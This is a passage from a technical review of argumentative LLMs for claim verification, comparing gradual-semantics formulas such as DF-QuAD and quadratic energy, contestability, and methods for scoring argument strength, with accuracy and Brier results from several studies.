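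Suppose the model instead gives the claim a base score of 0.8. If the attacker leads by $d$, the claim's strength is $0.8\,(1-d)$. The verdict becomes "false" only if this is 0.5 or less, which requires

$$d\ge 1-\frac{0.5}{0.8}=0.375$$

With a neutral claim score, any lead would have been enough. The same calculation for other claim scores gives this table:

| Claim's base score | Lead the attacker needs | Supporter score above which no attacker can win |
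|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 0.7 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column follows because no attacker can score above 1. The same rule works in reverse for claims below 0.5, so a claim at 0.2 needs a supporter that outscores the attacker by more than 0.375 to rise above 0.5.

The lead required to overturn a claim never exceeds 0.5, so strong enough arguments can overturn a claim with any score. But models tend to state high confidence in most things, which tends to keep the lead small. If the supporter gets 0.80 and the attacker 0.95, the attacker leads by only 0.15, which overturns the claim only if its score is below about 0.59.

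The Kepler illustration shows how strong this effect can be. Freedman and colleagues report a final strength of 0.75. With a supporting argument at 0.85 and an attacking argument at 0.70, DF-QuAD gives that result only if the claim started at about 0.71. Even an attacking score of 1 would have left the claim at 0.60, so the claim's own score had already settled the verdict. The system disagreed with direct questioning because the model replied "false" when asked for a verdict but gave a probability above 50% when asked for a number.

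Whether this muting is good depends on which is more accurate, the model's direct judgement of the claim or its comparison of the arguments.

### Scores near 1 and other formulas

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that DF-QuAD behaves oddly when arguments have scores of exactly 1. A single unopposed attacker at 1 reduces the claim's score to 0, whatever its base score. If one supporter at 1 is added, the claim returns to its base score and stays there however many more attackers are added.

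A milder version of this problem affects any system with several arguments per side. With one argument on each side, scored 0.7 and 0.6, the stronger side leads by 0.1. With four on each side at the same scores, the combined strengths are 0.992 and 0.974, and the lead shrinks to 0.018. Adding more arguments moves both combined strengths closer to 1, so the claim stays close to its own base score.

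Other formulas are less sensitive to a single high score. One is quadratic energy, which adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' to get a balance $\alpha$. It then moves the base score towards 0 or 1 by the fraction

$$E=\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}$$

An unopposed attacker with a score of 1 therefore halves the claim's score instead of reducing it to 0. Squaring also shrinks small leads, so to overturn a claim with a base score of 0.8, the attacker has to lead by 0.775, about twice as much as under DF-QuAD.

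*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the choice of formula changes a decision. In its example, a robot feeding a patient uses six arguments to choose between a slow and a fast pace. The study converted 30,000 random sets of preferences and settings into base scores. When those scores were spread evenly around 0.5, quadratic energy and a formula called Euler-based chose the same pace 98% of the time, while DF-QuAD agreed with quadratic energy 85% of the time and with Euler-based 84%. Without that restriction on the scores, DF-QuAD's agreement with each fell to 81%. DF-QuAD differed most from the other two when base scores were near 0 or 1, where the stated confidence of many models lies.

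The final strengths can differ even when the verdicts agree. Alfano and colleagues give an example in which a claim has a base score of 0.5, its attacker has 0.9, and its two supporters have 0.1 and 0.2. The claim's final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under a restricted Euler-based formula. They also report 0.62 for a fourth formula, which would reverse the verdict, but the equation they print for it gives 0.35, in which case all four formulas would return "false".

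### The original experiments

Freedman and colleagues tested their system on three sets of 500 claims, each half true and half false. They made the claims by having language models rewrite question-answer pairs as statements, which they then checked by hand:

- TruthfulClaim comes from TruthfulQA and covers common misconceptions.
- StrategyClaim comes from StrategyQA, whose questions usually take several steps of reasoning.
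- MedClaim comes from medical board exams, and each claim includes background information that the model should treat as true.

The seven main models were Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Three baselines used no arguments. In the first, the model answered whether the claim was true or false. In the second, it gave its confidence in the claim, and the claim was accepted if that confidence was above 50%. In the third, chain-of-thought, it reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven models.

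| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence in the claim | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Arguments, neutral claim score, depth 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Arguments, neutral claim score, depth 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Arguments, estimated claim score, depth 1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
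| Arguments, estimated claim score, depth 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

At depth 1, estimating the claim's score raised accuracy in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it by one percentage point in the other. The largest gains were for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went from 0.60 to 0.73 on TruthfulClaim and from 0.56 to 0.70 on StrategyClaim. A second layer of arguments made little difference.

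The second row of the table is a more informative baseline because it uses almost the same prompt that produces the estimated claim score, and the same cut-off, so it shows how the system would perform without arguments. Adding one argument on each side raised accuracy in nine combinations, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in six. Most changes were three percentage points or less, which is within chance for 500 claims. The arguments made the verdicts easier to inspect and dispute, but there is little evidence that they improved accuracy.

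GPT-4o, a larger model, gave a similar result. It got 85% of the MedClaim verdicts right when asked directly, and 82% when the verdict was based on its stated confidence. When arguments were used, its accuracy was 74% to 76% with a neutral claim score and 80% to 83% with an estimated one. Freedman and colleagues suggest that even powerful models have limited ability to write and score arguments without training for the task. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

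The choice of prompts may have made the neutral version look slightly worse than it is. In a pilot with Mistral and Mixtral, Freedman and colleagues tried three prompts for writing arguments and three for scoring them, then kept the pair with the best average accuracy. That pair was the most accurate with estimated claim scores, at 0.675. With neutral claim scores it reached 0.613, while another pair reached 0.638.

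The wording of the scoring prompt also affected accuracy in the pilot. With the same prompt for writing arguments, the three scoring prompts gave average accuracies of 0.591, 0.647 and 0.675 when the claim's score was estimated. Using the claim's score alone gave 0.596, 0.645 and 0.650, and using arguments with a neutral claim score gave 0.590, 0.601 and 0.613. A better scoring prompt seems to have helped mainly by improving the claim's score.

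The researchers also reran the main experiments with quadratic energy. At depth 1 with a neutral claim score, its accuracy matched DF-QuAD's to two decimals in all 21 combinations, as the derivation above predicts, because the higher-scoring argument wins under either formula. With estimated claim scores, the two formulas' accuracies differed by at most two percentage points at depth 1, although quadratic energy makes the claim's score much harder to overturn. So under DF-QuAD, either the arguments rarely overturned the claim's score, or they did so incorrectly about as often as correctly.

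### When estimating the claim's score does harm

A later experiment found the opposite effect. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds one general QBAF for each treatment, with the recommendation of that treatment at the root. For each patient, the system removes the arguments that do not apply and computes the strength of those that remain.

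The tests covered nine treatments for 360 invented patients, with correct answers from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. ArgEval and an adapted version of the original ArgLLM each ran with a neutral root score and with an estimated one, giving 12 matched pairs across two models and several settings. In all 12 pairs, estimating the root score lowered the share of recommendations that were correct. For one version of ArgEval with Qwen3-30B, the share fell from 88% to 74%.

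This is probably because ArgEval estimates the root score before it receives any information about the patient. A treatment that is good in general gets a high score, which reduces the effect of arguments that it is wrong for this person. The adapted ArgLLM was given the patient's details, and its share fell by only about two percentage points. Its ranking of the treatments improved slightly in three of its four pairs.

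An estimated score is therefore most useful when the model has seen everything relevant to the claim. Giving the claim a neutral score is also common in later work. For example, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* fixes the claim's score at 0.5 and trains a model to score the arguments.

### Contesting a base score

People can dispute a verdict by changing the scores behind it. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, Mixtral wrongly rejected a claim from StrategyClaim because it had given a fallacious attacking argument a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 corrected the verdict to "true".

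Freedman and colleagues call the guarantee behind such edits base score contestability. It depends on whether an argument ultimately favors the claim. An argument is "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. An attacker of an attacker is therefore pro. The guarantee has two parts:

- Raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength.
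- Raising the base score of a con argument never raises the claim's strength.

They prove that DF-QuAD has this property by following a change in a base score along the path to the claim. Each support passes the change on in the same direction, and each attack reverses it, so an even number of attacks restores the original direction. DF-QuAD also guarantees that adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength and adding a con argument never raises it, whereas telling a chatbot that it has made a mistake has no guaranteed effect.

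The word "never" allows edits that have no effect. Under DF-QuAD, if a claim already has a supporter with strength 1, raising a second supporter's strength from 0.2 to 0.9 does not change the claim's strength. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version, in which the claim's strength must change unless scores are at the extremes.

An edit can change a claim's strength without changing the verdict. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.8, a supporter at 0.7 and an attacker at 0.6. If a user thinks the attacker is decisive and raises it to 1, the claim's strength falls only to 0.56 and the verdict is still "true". Attacking the supporter can change the verdict. A new argument against the supporter, scored at 0.9, cuts the supporter's strength to 0.07, and the claim falls to 0.38 even with the original attacker at 0.6.

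The guarantee also applies when users are mistaken, so they can push a correct verdict in the wrong direction. It ensures that the system responds predictably to a correction, but someone still has to know which score is wrong.

### Sliders and lasting corrections

ArgLLM-App, the web tool of Dejl and colleagues, lets users make these edits. One example is the claim "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", with six arguments. Each argument has a slider and buttons for adding a supporter or an attacker. Users can also type new information into a chat, which the tool can turn into arguments and attach where they belong.

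Before starting, users choose a depth of 1 or 2, up to four supporters and four attackers per argument, and one of three formulas (DF-QuAD, quadratic energy or Euler-based). The depth limit keeps the tree readable, although users can add deeper arguments by hand. They can also upload PDFs for the model to use when writing arguments. The tool works only with OpenAI's models.

Four arguments per side is a risky setting with DF-QuAD because a side's combined strength approaches 1 as arguments are added. If all eight arguments have scores around 0.9, moving one slider from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers that side's combined strength only from 0.9999 to 0.9995. With one argument per side, the same edit would lower it from 0.9 to 0.5.

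Edits of this kind correct a single case, and the system may repeat the mistake on the next claim. In ArgEval, a correction carries over to other patients because every patient's tree for a given treatment comes from the same general QBAF. Its developers tested this in a case study of an elderly patient for whom the system had ranked an unsuitable course of radiotherapy too highly. They slightly raised the scores of the arguments against that treatment, lowered those in favor, and clarified the descriptions of two patient details that the system had failed to extract. Across all 360 patients, the share of matching recommendations rose from 80% to 88%. The study did not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the clearer descriptions. A bad edit would also spread to other patients.

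## Testing uncertainty methods inside argumentative LLMs

An argumentative LLM can also be used to test scoring methods. A researcher keeps the claims, model and formula fixed, changes the method that supplies the base scores, and counts the correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues did this with stated confidence, which they call direct prompting, and three sampling-based methods (semantic entropy, eccentricity and LUQ). Stated confidence performed best overall, although it is the simplest of the four and requires the least computation. But half of their settings are a weak test of the argument scores.

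### Grading argument scores with claim labels

Using claim labels to grade argument scores assumes that arguments for the wrong verdict will generally be less convincing, so a good method should give them lower scores. If Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, the argument supporting that claim should score higher than the one attacking it. The formula then returns "true", and the researcher can check that against the label without judging either argument.

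The assumption holds only on average. A model can write a weak argument for a true claim and a persuasive one for a false claim, especially in TruthfulClaim, which covers common misconceptions. Such pairs hurt the best methods most, because a perfect judge of arguments would score the persuasive argument higher and get the verdict wrong, while a coin flip would get it right half the time.

### Models, settings and prompts

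The study used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, with the two open models compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. It reused the 500 claims that Freedman and colleagues had taken from each of TruthfulClaim, StrategyClaim and MedClaim, half of them true. Each model ran on each dataset at depth 1 and depth 2, with both a neutral claim score of 0.5 and an estimated one, giving 36 configurations.

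Semantic entropy covers only 24 of them, because the version in the LM-Polygraph library needs token probabilities and did not work with GPT-4o mini. The version that counts samples needs only text, so it could have covered the missing ones.

The sampling methods could not score the claims, so every estimated claim score came from prompting. The configurations that tested a sampling method therefore combine a stated score for the claim with sampled scores for the arguments.

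The rating prompt asks whether an argument makes a compelling case. It describes the model as "an analyst evaluating the validity and relevance of arguments" and suggests moderate values when the model is unsure. At depth 2, the model rates each second-layer argument in relation to the argument one level up, without seeing the original claim.

Zhou and colleagues took this prompt unchanged from the original system but corrected the one for writing arguments. Under the original prompt, the model was to write an argument only if a convincing one existed, explained as a non-zero probability that the claim was true, and otherwise reply "N/A". That condition is backwards for attacking arguments, because a model that is certain a claim is false could decline to attack it. The corrected condition is a non-zero probability that the claim is false. The change seems to have had little effect on the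 overall results. With stated confidence, estimated claim scores and depth 1, GPT-4o mini reached accuracies of 0.816, 0.742 and 0.718 on the three datasets, against 0.81, 0.74 and 0.71 in the original experiments.

### From ten samples to a base score

For the sampling methods, the library generated ten samples per input. The paper does not give the exact prompt for these samples, but it refers to "semantic consistency among multiple arguments", so they were most likely ten new arguments for the same side of the same claim. This fits how the library works. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.sample* generates ten texts from the input prompt by default, and its *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.semantic_matrix* uses the NLI model to compare those texts only with one another.

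On this reading, a supporting argument's base score depends on how similar ten sampled supporting arguments are, and the argument in the tree need not be one of the ten. The model can also reply "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument. If it does so all ten times, the samples agree perfectly, and the missing argument would get the highest possible confidence unless the system handles such replies separately.

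To turn the raw uncertainties into scores between 0 and 1, Zhou and colleagues sorted them into 20 quantile bins, each with about the same number of arguments, and mapped the bins linearly onto that range. At depth 1, 500 claims have 1,000 arguments, so each bin holds about 50. If the bin scores run in even steps from 0 to 1, the 50 arguments with the most disagreement get 0, the next 50 get 0.053, and the 50 with the least get 1.

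They preferred quantile bins to linear scaling because quantile bins handle skewed scores better. With linear scaling, one extreme value can squeeze all the others into a narrow range. But quantile bins always fill the whole range, even if the arguments barely differ in how much their samples agree, so a trivial difference in raw uncertainty can become a large difference in base score.

### Stated confidence wins clearly when the claim starts neutral

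Stated confidence had the best accuracy in 25 of the 36 configurations and LUQ in 10, with one tie between them. Semantic entropy and eccentricity were each best once. Stated confidence's largest lead over the next best method was 14.6 percentage points, for GPT-4o mini on TruthfulClaim at depth 2 with a neutral claim score, and it never trailed the best method by more than 2.8 points.

To test significance, the researchers resampled the claims 5,000 times and computed a 95% interval for the accuracy difference between each pair of methods. Of the 180 intervals, 74 excluded zero. Stated confidence was the better method in 44 of these, LUQ in 24, semantic entropy in 6 and eccentricity in none. In 21 of the 24 intervals that favored LUQ, the other method was eccentricity. Stated confidence was never significantly worse than any other method. If there were no real differences, about nine of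 the 180 intervals would exclude zero by chance, so the number of tests does not explain the overall pattern.

These totals combine two quite different situations, so the table splits the wins by the claim's starting score. A tie counts as a win for both methods.

| Method | Best accuracy, neutral claim | Best accuracy, estimated claim | Best Brier score, neutral claim | Best Brier score, estimated claim |
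|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 16 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| LUQ | 3 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Eccentricity | 0 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

The significant results follow the same pattern. Stated confidence was significantly better in 33 of its 48 comparisons when the claim's starting score was fixed at 0.5, but in only 11 of 48 when the model estimated that score. Against LUQ alone, it was significantly better in 11 of 18 comparisons with the fixed score and 2 of 18 with the estimated score.

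Average accuracies show how far the methods converge. Each figure below covers three datasets and two depths.

| Model and claim score | Stated confidence | LUQ | Semantic entropy | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, neutral | 0.605 | 0.583 | 0.571 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, estimated | 0.620 | 0.623 | 0.607 | 0.574 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neutral | 0.639 | 0.553 | 0.516 | 0.491 |
| Gemma 2 9B, estimated | 0.672 | 0.660 | 0.667 | 0.654 |
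| GPT-4o mini, neutral | 0.688 | 0.588 | – | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o mini, estimated | 0.757 | 0.734 | – | 0.705 |

When the claim has a neutral score, eccentricity performs at about chance for all three models, and semantic entropy performs only slightly better than chance for Gemma. When the claim's score is estimated, all the methods appear to perform reasonably well, but most of that performance comes from the stated claim score they share.

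The advantage of stated confidence also varies with the model. It was best or tied in 11 of 12 configurations for GPT-4o mini, 8 for Gemma and 6 for Llama. Seven of LUQ's ten wins came with Llama, including all four StrategyClaim settings, though in those settings it was never significantly better than stated confidence. More capable models may rate arguments better, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

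### Ignoring the arguments would have done about as well

The settings with an estimated claim score need to be compared with a baseline that uses the claim's score alone, with no arguments. Zhou and colleagues did not include this baseline, but Freedman and colleagues measured it for two of the same models on the same claims. The table compares it with the depth 1 results.

| Source of argument scores | GPT-4o mini: Truthful, Strategy, Med | Gemma 2 9B: Truthful, Strategy, Med |
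|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 0.79, 0.74, 0.71 | 0.74, 0.71, 0.58 |
| Stated confidence | 0.82, 0.74, 0.72 | 0.73, 0.71, 0.58 |
| LUQ | 0.78, 0.72, 0.66 | 0.71, 0.67, 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | – | 0.75, 0.67, 0.58 |
| Eccentricity | 0.72, 0.68, 0.66 | 0.71, 0.63, 0.58 |

For GPT-4o mini, verdicts were less accurate with arguments scored by LUQ or eccentricity than with no arguments. With stated confidence, accuracy roughly matched the no-argument baseline. That baseline comes from a separate run with a slightly different prompt, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful, but eccentricity's losses of 5 to 7 points are probably real.

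A method that gave every argument the same score would leave the claim's score unchanged at depth 1, so its results would match the first row. With GPT-4o mini, it would beat LUQ on all three datasets without assessing the arguments at all. When the claim score is estimated, the test therefore partly rewards methods for leaving that score mostly unchanged.

Quantile bins make this harder for the sampling methods. Under DF-QuAD, a claim with a score of 0.8 becomes "false" only if the attacker leads by at least 0.375. If the two argument scores are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of such a lead is

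$$\frac{(1-0.375)^2}{2}\approx 0.20$$

Uninformative scores would therefore overturn about a fifth of the claims that the model had rated 0.8, whether or not those ratings were right.

### Brier scores worse than always answering 0.5

Stated confidence had the best Brier score in 18 of the 36 configurations, LUQ in 9, semantic entropy in 7 and eccentricity in 2. These scores treat the claim's final strength as the probability that the claim is true. Even stated confidence often scored poorly, and in 11 configurations it did worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get.

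The worst case is Gemma on MedClaim, where the Brier score ranged from 0.297 to 0.353 although 58% to 60% of the verdicts were right. For comparison, a system that always put 90% on its verdict and was right 58% of the time would score

$$0.58\times0.1^2+0.42\times0.9^2=0.346$$

An overconfident claim score cannot explain all of this, because the result was already 0.297 with a neutral claim at depth 1. If every verdict had the same strength, that figure would require a strength of about 0.83 on the chosen side, which means a gap of about 0.67 between the two arguments' scores. Gemma apparently rated one medical argument far above the other, and it picked the wrong one 40% of the time.

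Uninformative scores also produce Brier scores above 0.25. If the claim's strength $\sigma$ averages 0.5 and has no relation to the truth, the expected score on a balanced dataset is

$$\mathrm{BS}=0.25+\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)$$

At depth 1, two unrelated argument scores spread evenly over the range give a variance of 0.042, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.29. Eccentricity's Brier score averaged 0.283 in the depth-1 settings, close to what random base scores would produce.

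With an estimated claim score, the sampling methods had much better Brier scores. For the two open models, stated confidence had the best Brier score in only one of 12 such configurations. But sampled scores may do better here without containing useful information. Suppose a model gives claims a score of 0.9 but is right about only 60% of them. Without arguments, its Brier score is 0.33. If we add arguments that give a randomly chosen side a lead of one third, half the claims rise to 0.933 and half fall to 0.6. No verdict changes, but the Brier score improves to 0.30. On average, the random lead pulls an extreme claim score towards the middle, which helps if the score was too extreme.

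Llama's results on StrategyClaim are similar. With an estimated claim score at depth 1, its Brier score was 0.324 with stated confidence, 0.303 with semantic entropy and 0.300 with LUQ, and its accuracy was about 0.60 with all three methods. Using a neutral claim score instead lowered the Brier score for stated confidence to 0.239, with almost the same accuracy.

### What accuracy measures

The cleanest test of the argument scores is depth 1 with a neutral claim. There the higher-scoring argument decides the verdict, so accuracy depends on how a method ranks the two arguments and not on calibration. Let $w$ be the probability that the argument on the correct side scores higher, and $t$ the probability of a tie. A tie counts as "false", which is right for half of the claims in a balanced dataset. If ties are equally common for true and false claims,

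$$\text{accuracy}=w+\frac{t}{2}$$

This measure has the same form as AUROC, except that each comparison is between two arguments about the same claim. The averages over models and datasets were 0.642 for stated confidence, meaning that even the best method favored the correct side less than two thirds of the time, 0.575 for LUQ, 0.538 for semantic entropy (two models only) and 0.513 for eccentricity.

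This test never compares arguments about different claims, so a method could do well on it and still generally score arguments on one topic higher than those on another. That would matter to someone using the scores to choose which arguments in a large collection to check first.

Quantile binning creates ties, but these explain little of the gap. If the two arguments fell into bins independently, they would tie on 5% of claims. LUQ's comparisons are right 57% of the time, so replacing them with coin flips on 5% of claims would lower accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. Arguments about the same claim may well tie more often, but even a 20% tie rate would lower accuracy by only about 1.5 points, and LUQ trailed by 7. Stated confidence must also produce some ties, since models tend to give round numbers. Ties would be more harmful in a dataset where most claims are true, because the system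 would get most tied claims wrong.

### Validity on one side, variation on the other

The methods also measure different things. The rating prompt has the model judge whether an argument is accurate and relevant, while a sampling method measures how much the text varies when the model generates arguments for one side. With a neutral claim at depth 1, the system in effect returns "true" if the supporting arguments are more alike than the attacking ones. There is no strong reason to expect this comparison to track the truth, and for eccentricity it didn't. In two of Gemma's StrategyClaim settings, eccentricity got only 46% and 45% of verdicts right. With 500 claims, this is barely distinguishable from chance, but it gives no sign that consistent arguments are good ones.

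Stated confidence also has an advantage that may have little to do with judging arguments. At depth 1, the rating prompt contains the claim. If the model would already classify a false claim as false, it can give even a well-written supporting argument a low score just because the argument supports the claim. The system then returns the right verdict without the model having assessed the argument.

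With a neutral claim at depth 1, GPT-4o mini's argument ratings gave accuracies of 0.748, 0.646 and 0.638, all below the 0.79, 0.74 and 0.71 from its direct rating of the claim. The model's knowledge of the claim could therefore account for all of the argument ratings' accuracy. Ruling this out would require a test with weak arguments for true claims and strong arguments for false ones, but claim labels don't identify such arguments.

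Where the information comes from doesn't matter to a developer who only wants correct verdicts, but it does matter if people read the base scores as an explanation. A user who sees 0.3 beside an argument will assume that the argument is weak, when the score may be low only because the model rates the conclusion as unlikely.

### Why the sampling methods did worse

Zhou and colleagues offer two main explanations. First, agreement among samples becomes harder to measure as texts grow longer, and the arguments are both long and contentious. A model may do better by estimating its uncertainty about such texts directly. Second, the sampling methods need an extra normalisation step, which can add noise.

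The first explanation is plausible, since sampling methods lose accuracy on long outputs in other benchmarks too. But it does not explain why LUQ did better than the other two, because the version tested did not split outputs into sentences. Zhou and colleagues suggest that LUQ may have benefited from using the entailment and contradiction scores directly.

Normalisation cannot be the main reason the sampling methods did badly. If supporters and attackers share the same quantile bins, binning preserves the order of their scores, apart from ties. Only that order matters at depth 1 with a neutral claim, and the sampling methods did badly there too. A better conversion to the 0-to-1 range might help with Brier scores and estimated claim scores, but it could not correct the order in which eccentricity ranks the two arguments.

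### What the comparison leaves open

When Freedman and colleagues introduced argumentative LLMs, they proposed two replacements for a single written confidence score: comparing sampled arguments by meaning, and taking a weighted value from the model's logits. Zhou and colleagues tested only the comparison of sampled arguments. They also left out a plain token score and P(True), although either would have worked with their two open models. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.p_true_sampling* provides the version of P(True) that shows the model several sampled answers first.

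Adding P(True) would be particularly informative because it could use nearly the same prompt as the stated score. If the two did equally well, the advantage would come from showing the model the argument and the claim together, but if they differed, how the score is read would matter too. P(True) did no better than random with two small models in the library's own benchmark, so it would not necessarily have performed best.

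Zhou and colleagues name several limits themselves:

- The models were small compared with the leading ones of the time.
- They ran each configuration only once, because of the cost.
- Quantile binning probably hurt the calibration and performance of the sampling methods.
- Every claim was simply true or false, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

Each experiment was run only once, and the significance tests don't account for variation between runs. They resample the claims, which measures how much a result depends on the choice of claims, but not how much it would change if the model wrote new arguments, as it would at a temperature of 0.7. Some of the narrower wins could easily reverse in a second run.

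Their argument about data contamination is also only partly convincing. The datasets come from well-known question sets that may be in the models' training data, but Zhou and colleagues expect this to matter less because the models write and score arguments instead of answering the questions. However, a memorised answer could still lead a model to favour the argument on the correct side. In half of the configurations, the model also rates the claim directly, and a memorised answer could help it do that too.

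They warn that someone with an agenda could build a scoring method that quietly favors it and then present the system's output as neutral reasoning. The formula would turn the biased scores into a verdict without correcting them, so people who present such results need to disclose how they obtained the scores.

### Confidence during a debate

The test by Zhou and colleagues relies on claim labels. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used a setting that can reveal overconfidence without any labels. They ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten models. After each round, both debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

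Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances of winning should add up to 100% and average 50%, whichever side deserves to win. The test therefore doesn't depend on the judge, which is useful because the study's AI jury proved unreliable. It resembles the coherence test for a claim and its negation, except that each probability comes from a model arguing for its own side.

The debaters' average confidence that they would win rose from 72.9% at the start to 83% at the end, although seeing the other side's arguments should have made at least one debater less confident. On average, the two sides' stated chances of winning added up to about 146% at first and 166% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning.

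One possible explanation is that each model estimated its chances as if its opponent were weaker. Prasad and Nguyen tested this by having models debate copies of themselves. In one version, they also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

| Debate | Average confidence at the start | Average confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83% |
| Against an identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
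| Against an identical copy, told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Debating an equal opponent reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. When told the correct probability, the models accepted it at first, but their confidence rose above it as they argued. Misjudging the opponent can explain part of the initial overconfidence, but not this rise. The confidence the models reported also did not always match the reasoning in their private notes.

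These results do not transfer directly to base scores, because a debater's chance of winning is a different quantity from the strength of an argument. Two opposing arguments can both deserve 0.8 if there are good reasons on each side, but two opponents cannot both have an 80% chance of winning. The rating prompt in an argumentative LLM also gives the model the role of an analyst rather than a debater defending a side.

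The DF-QuAD formula protects against part of the problem. The model does not need to become less confident when it reads a counterargument, because the formula lowers the claim's strength whenever the attacker's score rises relative to the supporter's. The formula also cancels overconfidence that both sides share. If a supporter and an attacker both get 0.83 when they should get 0.6, their scores are still equal, so the claim keeps its starting score.

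The protection fails when the inflation is uneven or the scores approach 1. Suppose the supporter should score 0.7 and the attacker 0.5, and the model adds 0.25 to both. The scores become 0.95 and 0.75, so the supporter still leads by 0.2. If the model adds 0.5 instead, both scores are capped at 1 and the lead disappears. For a neutral claim, the verdict then changes from "true" to "false".

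## Other ways to score arguments: training, comparison and several criteria

Prompting a model for a single number is still the usual way to score an argument, and none of the sampling methods that Zhou and colleagues tried did better overall. Other researchers have trained a model to produce the score, compared arguments in pairs, averaged scores on several criteria, or pooled scores from several models. Many of these systems also change which arguments the models write, so a gain in accuracy may have little to do with the scores. Only two of the six studies below, one on a trained scorer and one on pairwise comparison, measured accuracy after changing only the scores.

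### Training a scorer through the formula

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* presents a system that can answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false". A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength. The argument tree has one layer, with any number of arguments on each side. The claim starts at 0.5. A final strength of 1/3 or less means "false", 2/3 or more means "true", and anything in between means "uncertain".

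A base score model with three parts produces the argument scores. A template puts the claim, the argument and their relation (support or attack) into a prompt much like the one for stated confidence. A language model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, processes the prompt, and the system takes the model's internal representation of the text, a long list of numbers, instead of a written reply. A small neural network called the regression head turns this list into a score, which can be any value between 0 and 1, not just the round numbers that models tend to write.

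Training has two phases:

1. The priming phase adjusts only the regression head. The target for each argument is the score that the language model states when prompted, so the head first learns to imitate stated confidence.
2. The second phase also adjusts a small set of weights added to the language model. The arguments no longer have target scores. The base score model scores all the arguments for a claim, DF-QuAD combines them into a strength $\hat v$, and the loss is $(\hat v-v)^2$. The label $v$ is 1 for a true claim, 0.5 for an uncertain one and 0 for a false one.

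The second phase therefore needs an answer key only for claims, not for arguments. DF-QuAD is differentiable, which means that software can compute how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if any one score changed slightly. For a neutral claim and a supporter with score $s_i$, this rate of change works out as

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i}=(\hat v-v)\prod_{j\neq i}(1-s_j)$$

where the product runs over the other supporters. For an attacker, the sign is the opposite and the product runs over the other attackers.

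Suppose a true claim has supporters at 0.6 and 0.5 and an attacker at 0.7. The supporters combine to 0.8, so the claim's strength is 0.55 and the verdict is "uncertain". The error $\hat v-v$ is −0.45, so the loss's rates of change are −0.225 and −0.18 for the supporters' scores and +0.45 for the attacker's. Training reduces the loss by raising both supporters' scores and lowering the attacker's. The effect is strongest on the attacker because it is the only argument on its side.

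High scores weaken this signal. With four supporters each scored 0.9, the product is 0.001, so the claim's label barely affects any of their scores.

The label also can't show which argument is at fault. If a claim is true, training raises the scores of all the arguments for it, including irrelevant ones. These errors can partly cancel out over many claims, because if a kind of argument supports false claims as often as true ones, its score will rise about as often as it falls.

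The researchers also tried adding two losses. A consistency loss penalises different scores for paraphrases of the same argument. A ranking loss penalises scores unless they follow an expected order of quality, with a gap of at least 0.1 between arguments.

### Accuracy with the same arguments and different scores

The training set had 1,000 claims, and the true and false ones came from TruthfulClaim. Some scorers were trained on arguments that Qwen3-8B wrote, and others on arguments that GPT-5 wrote for about half of the claims.

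The researchers tested the scorers on two other sets. TFU (true, false, uncertain) has 750 claims, split almost equally among the three labels. AVeriTeC has 1,746 real-world claims, 68% of them false, so the researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three labels. Always giving the same answer would score about 0.33 on either set.

| Source of the verdict | TFU accuracy | AVeriTeC balanced accuracy |
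|---|---|---|
| Arguments, all scored 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 |
| Arguments, prompted scores | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Scorer trained on GPT-5 arguments, priming only | 0.588 | 0.410 |
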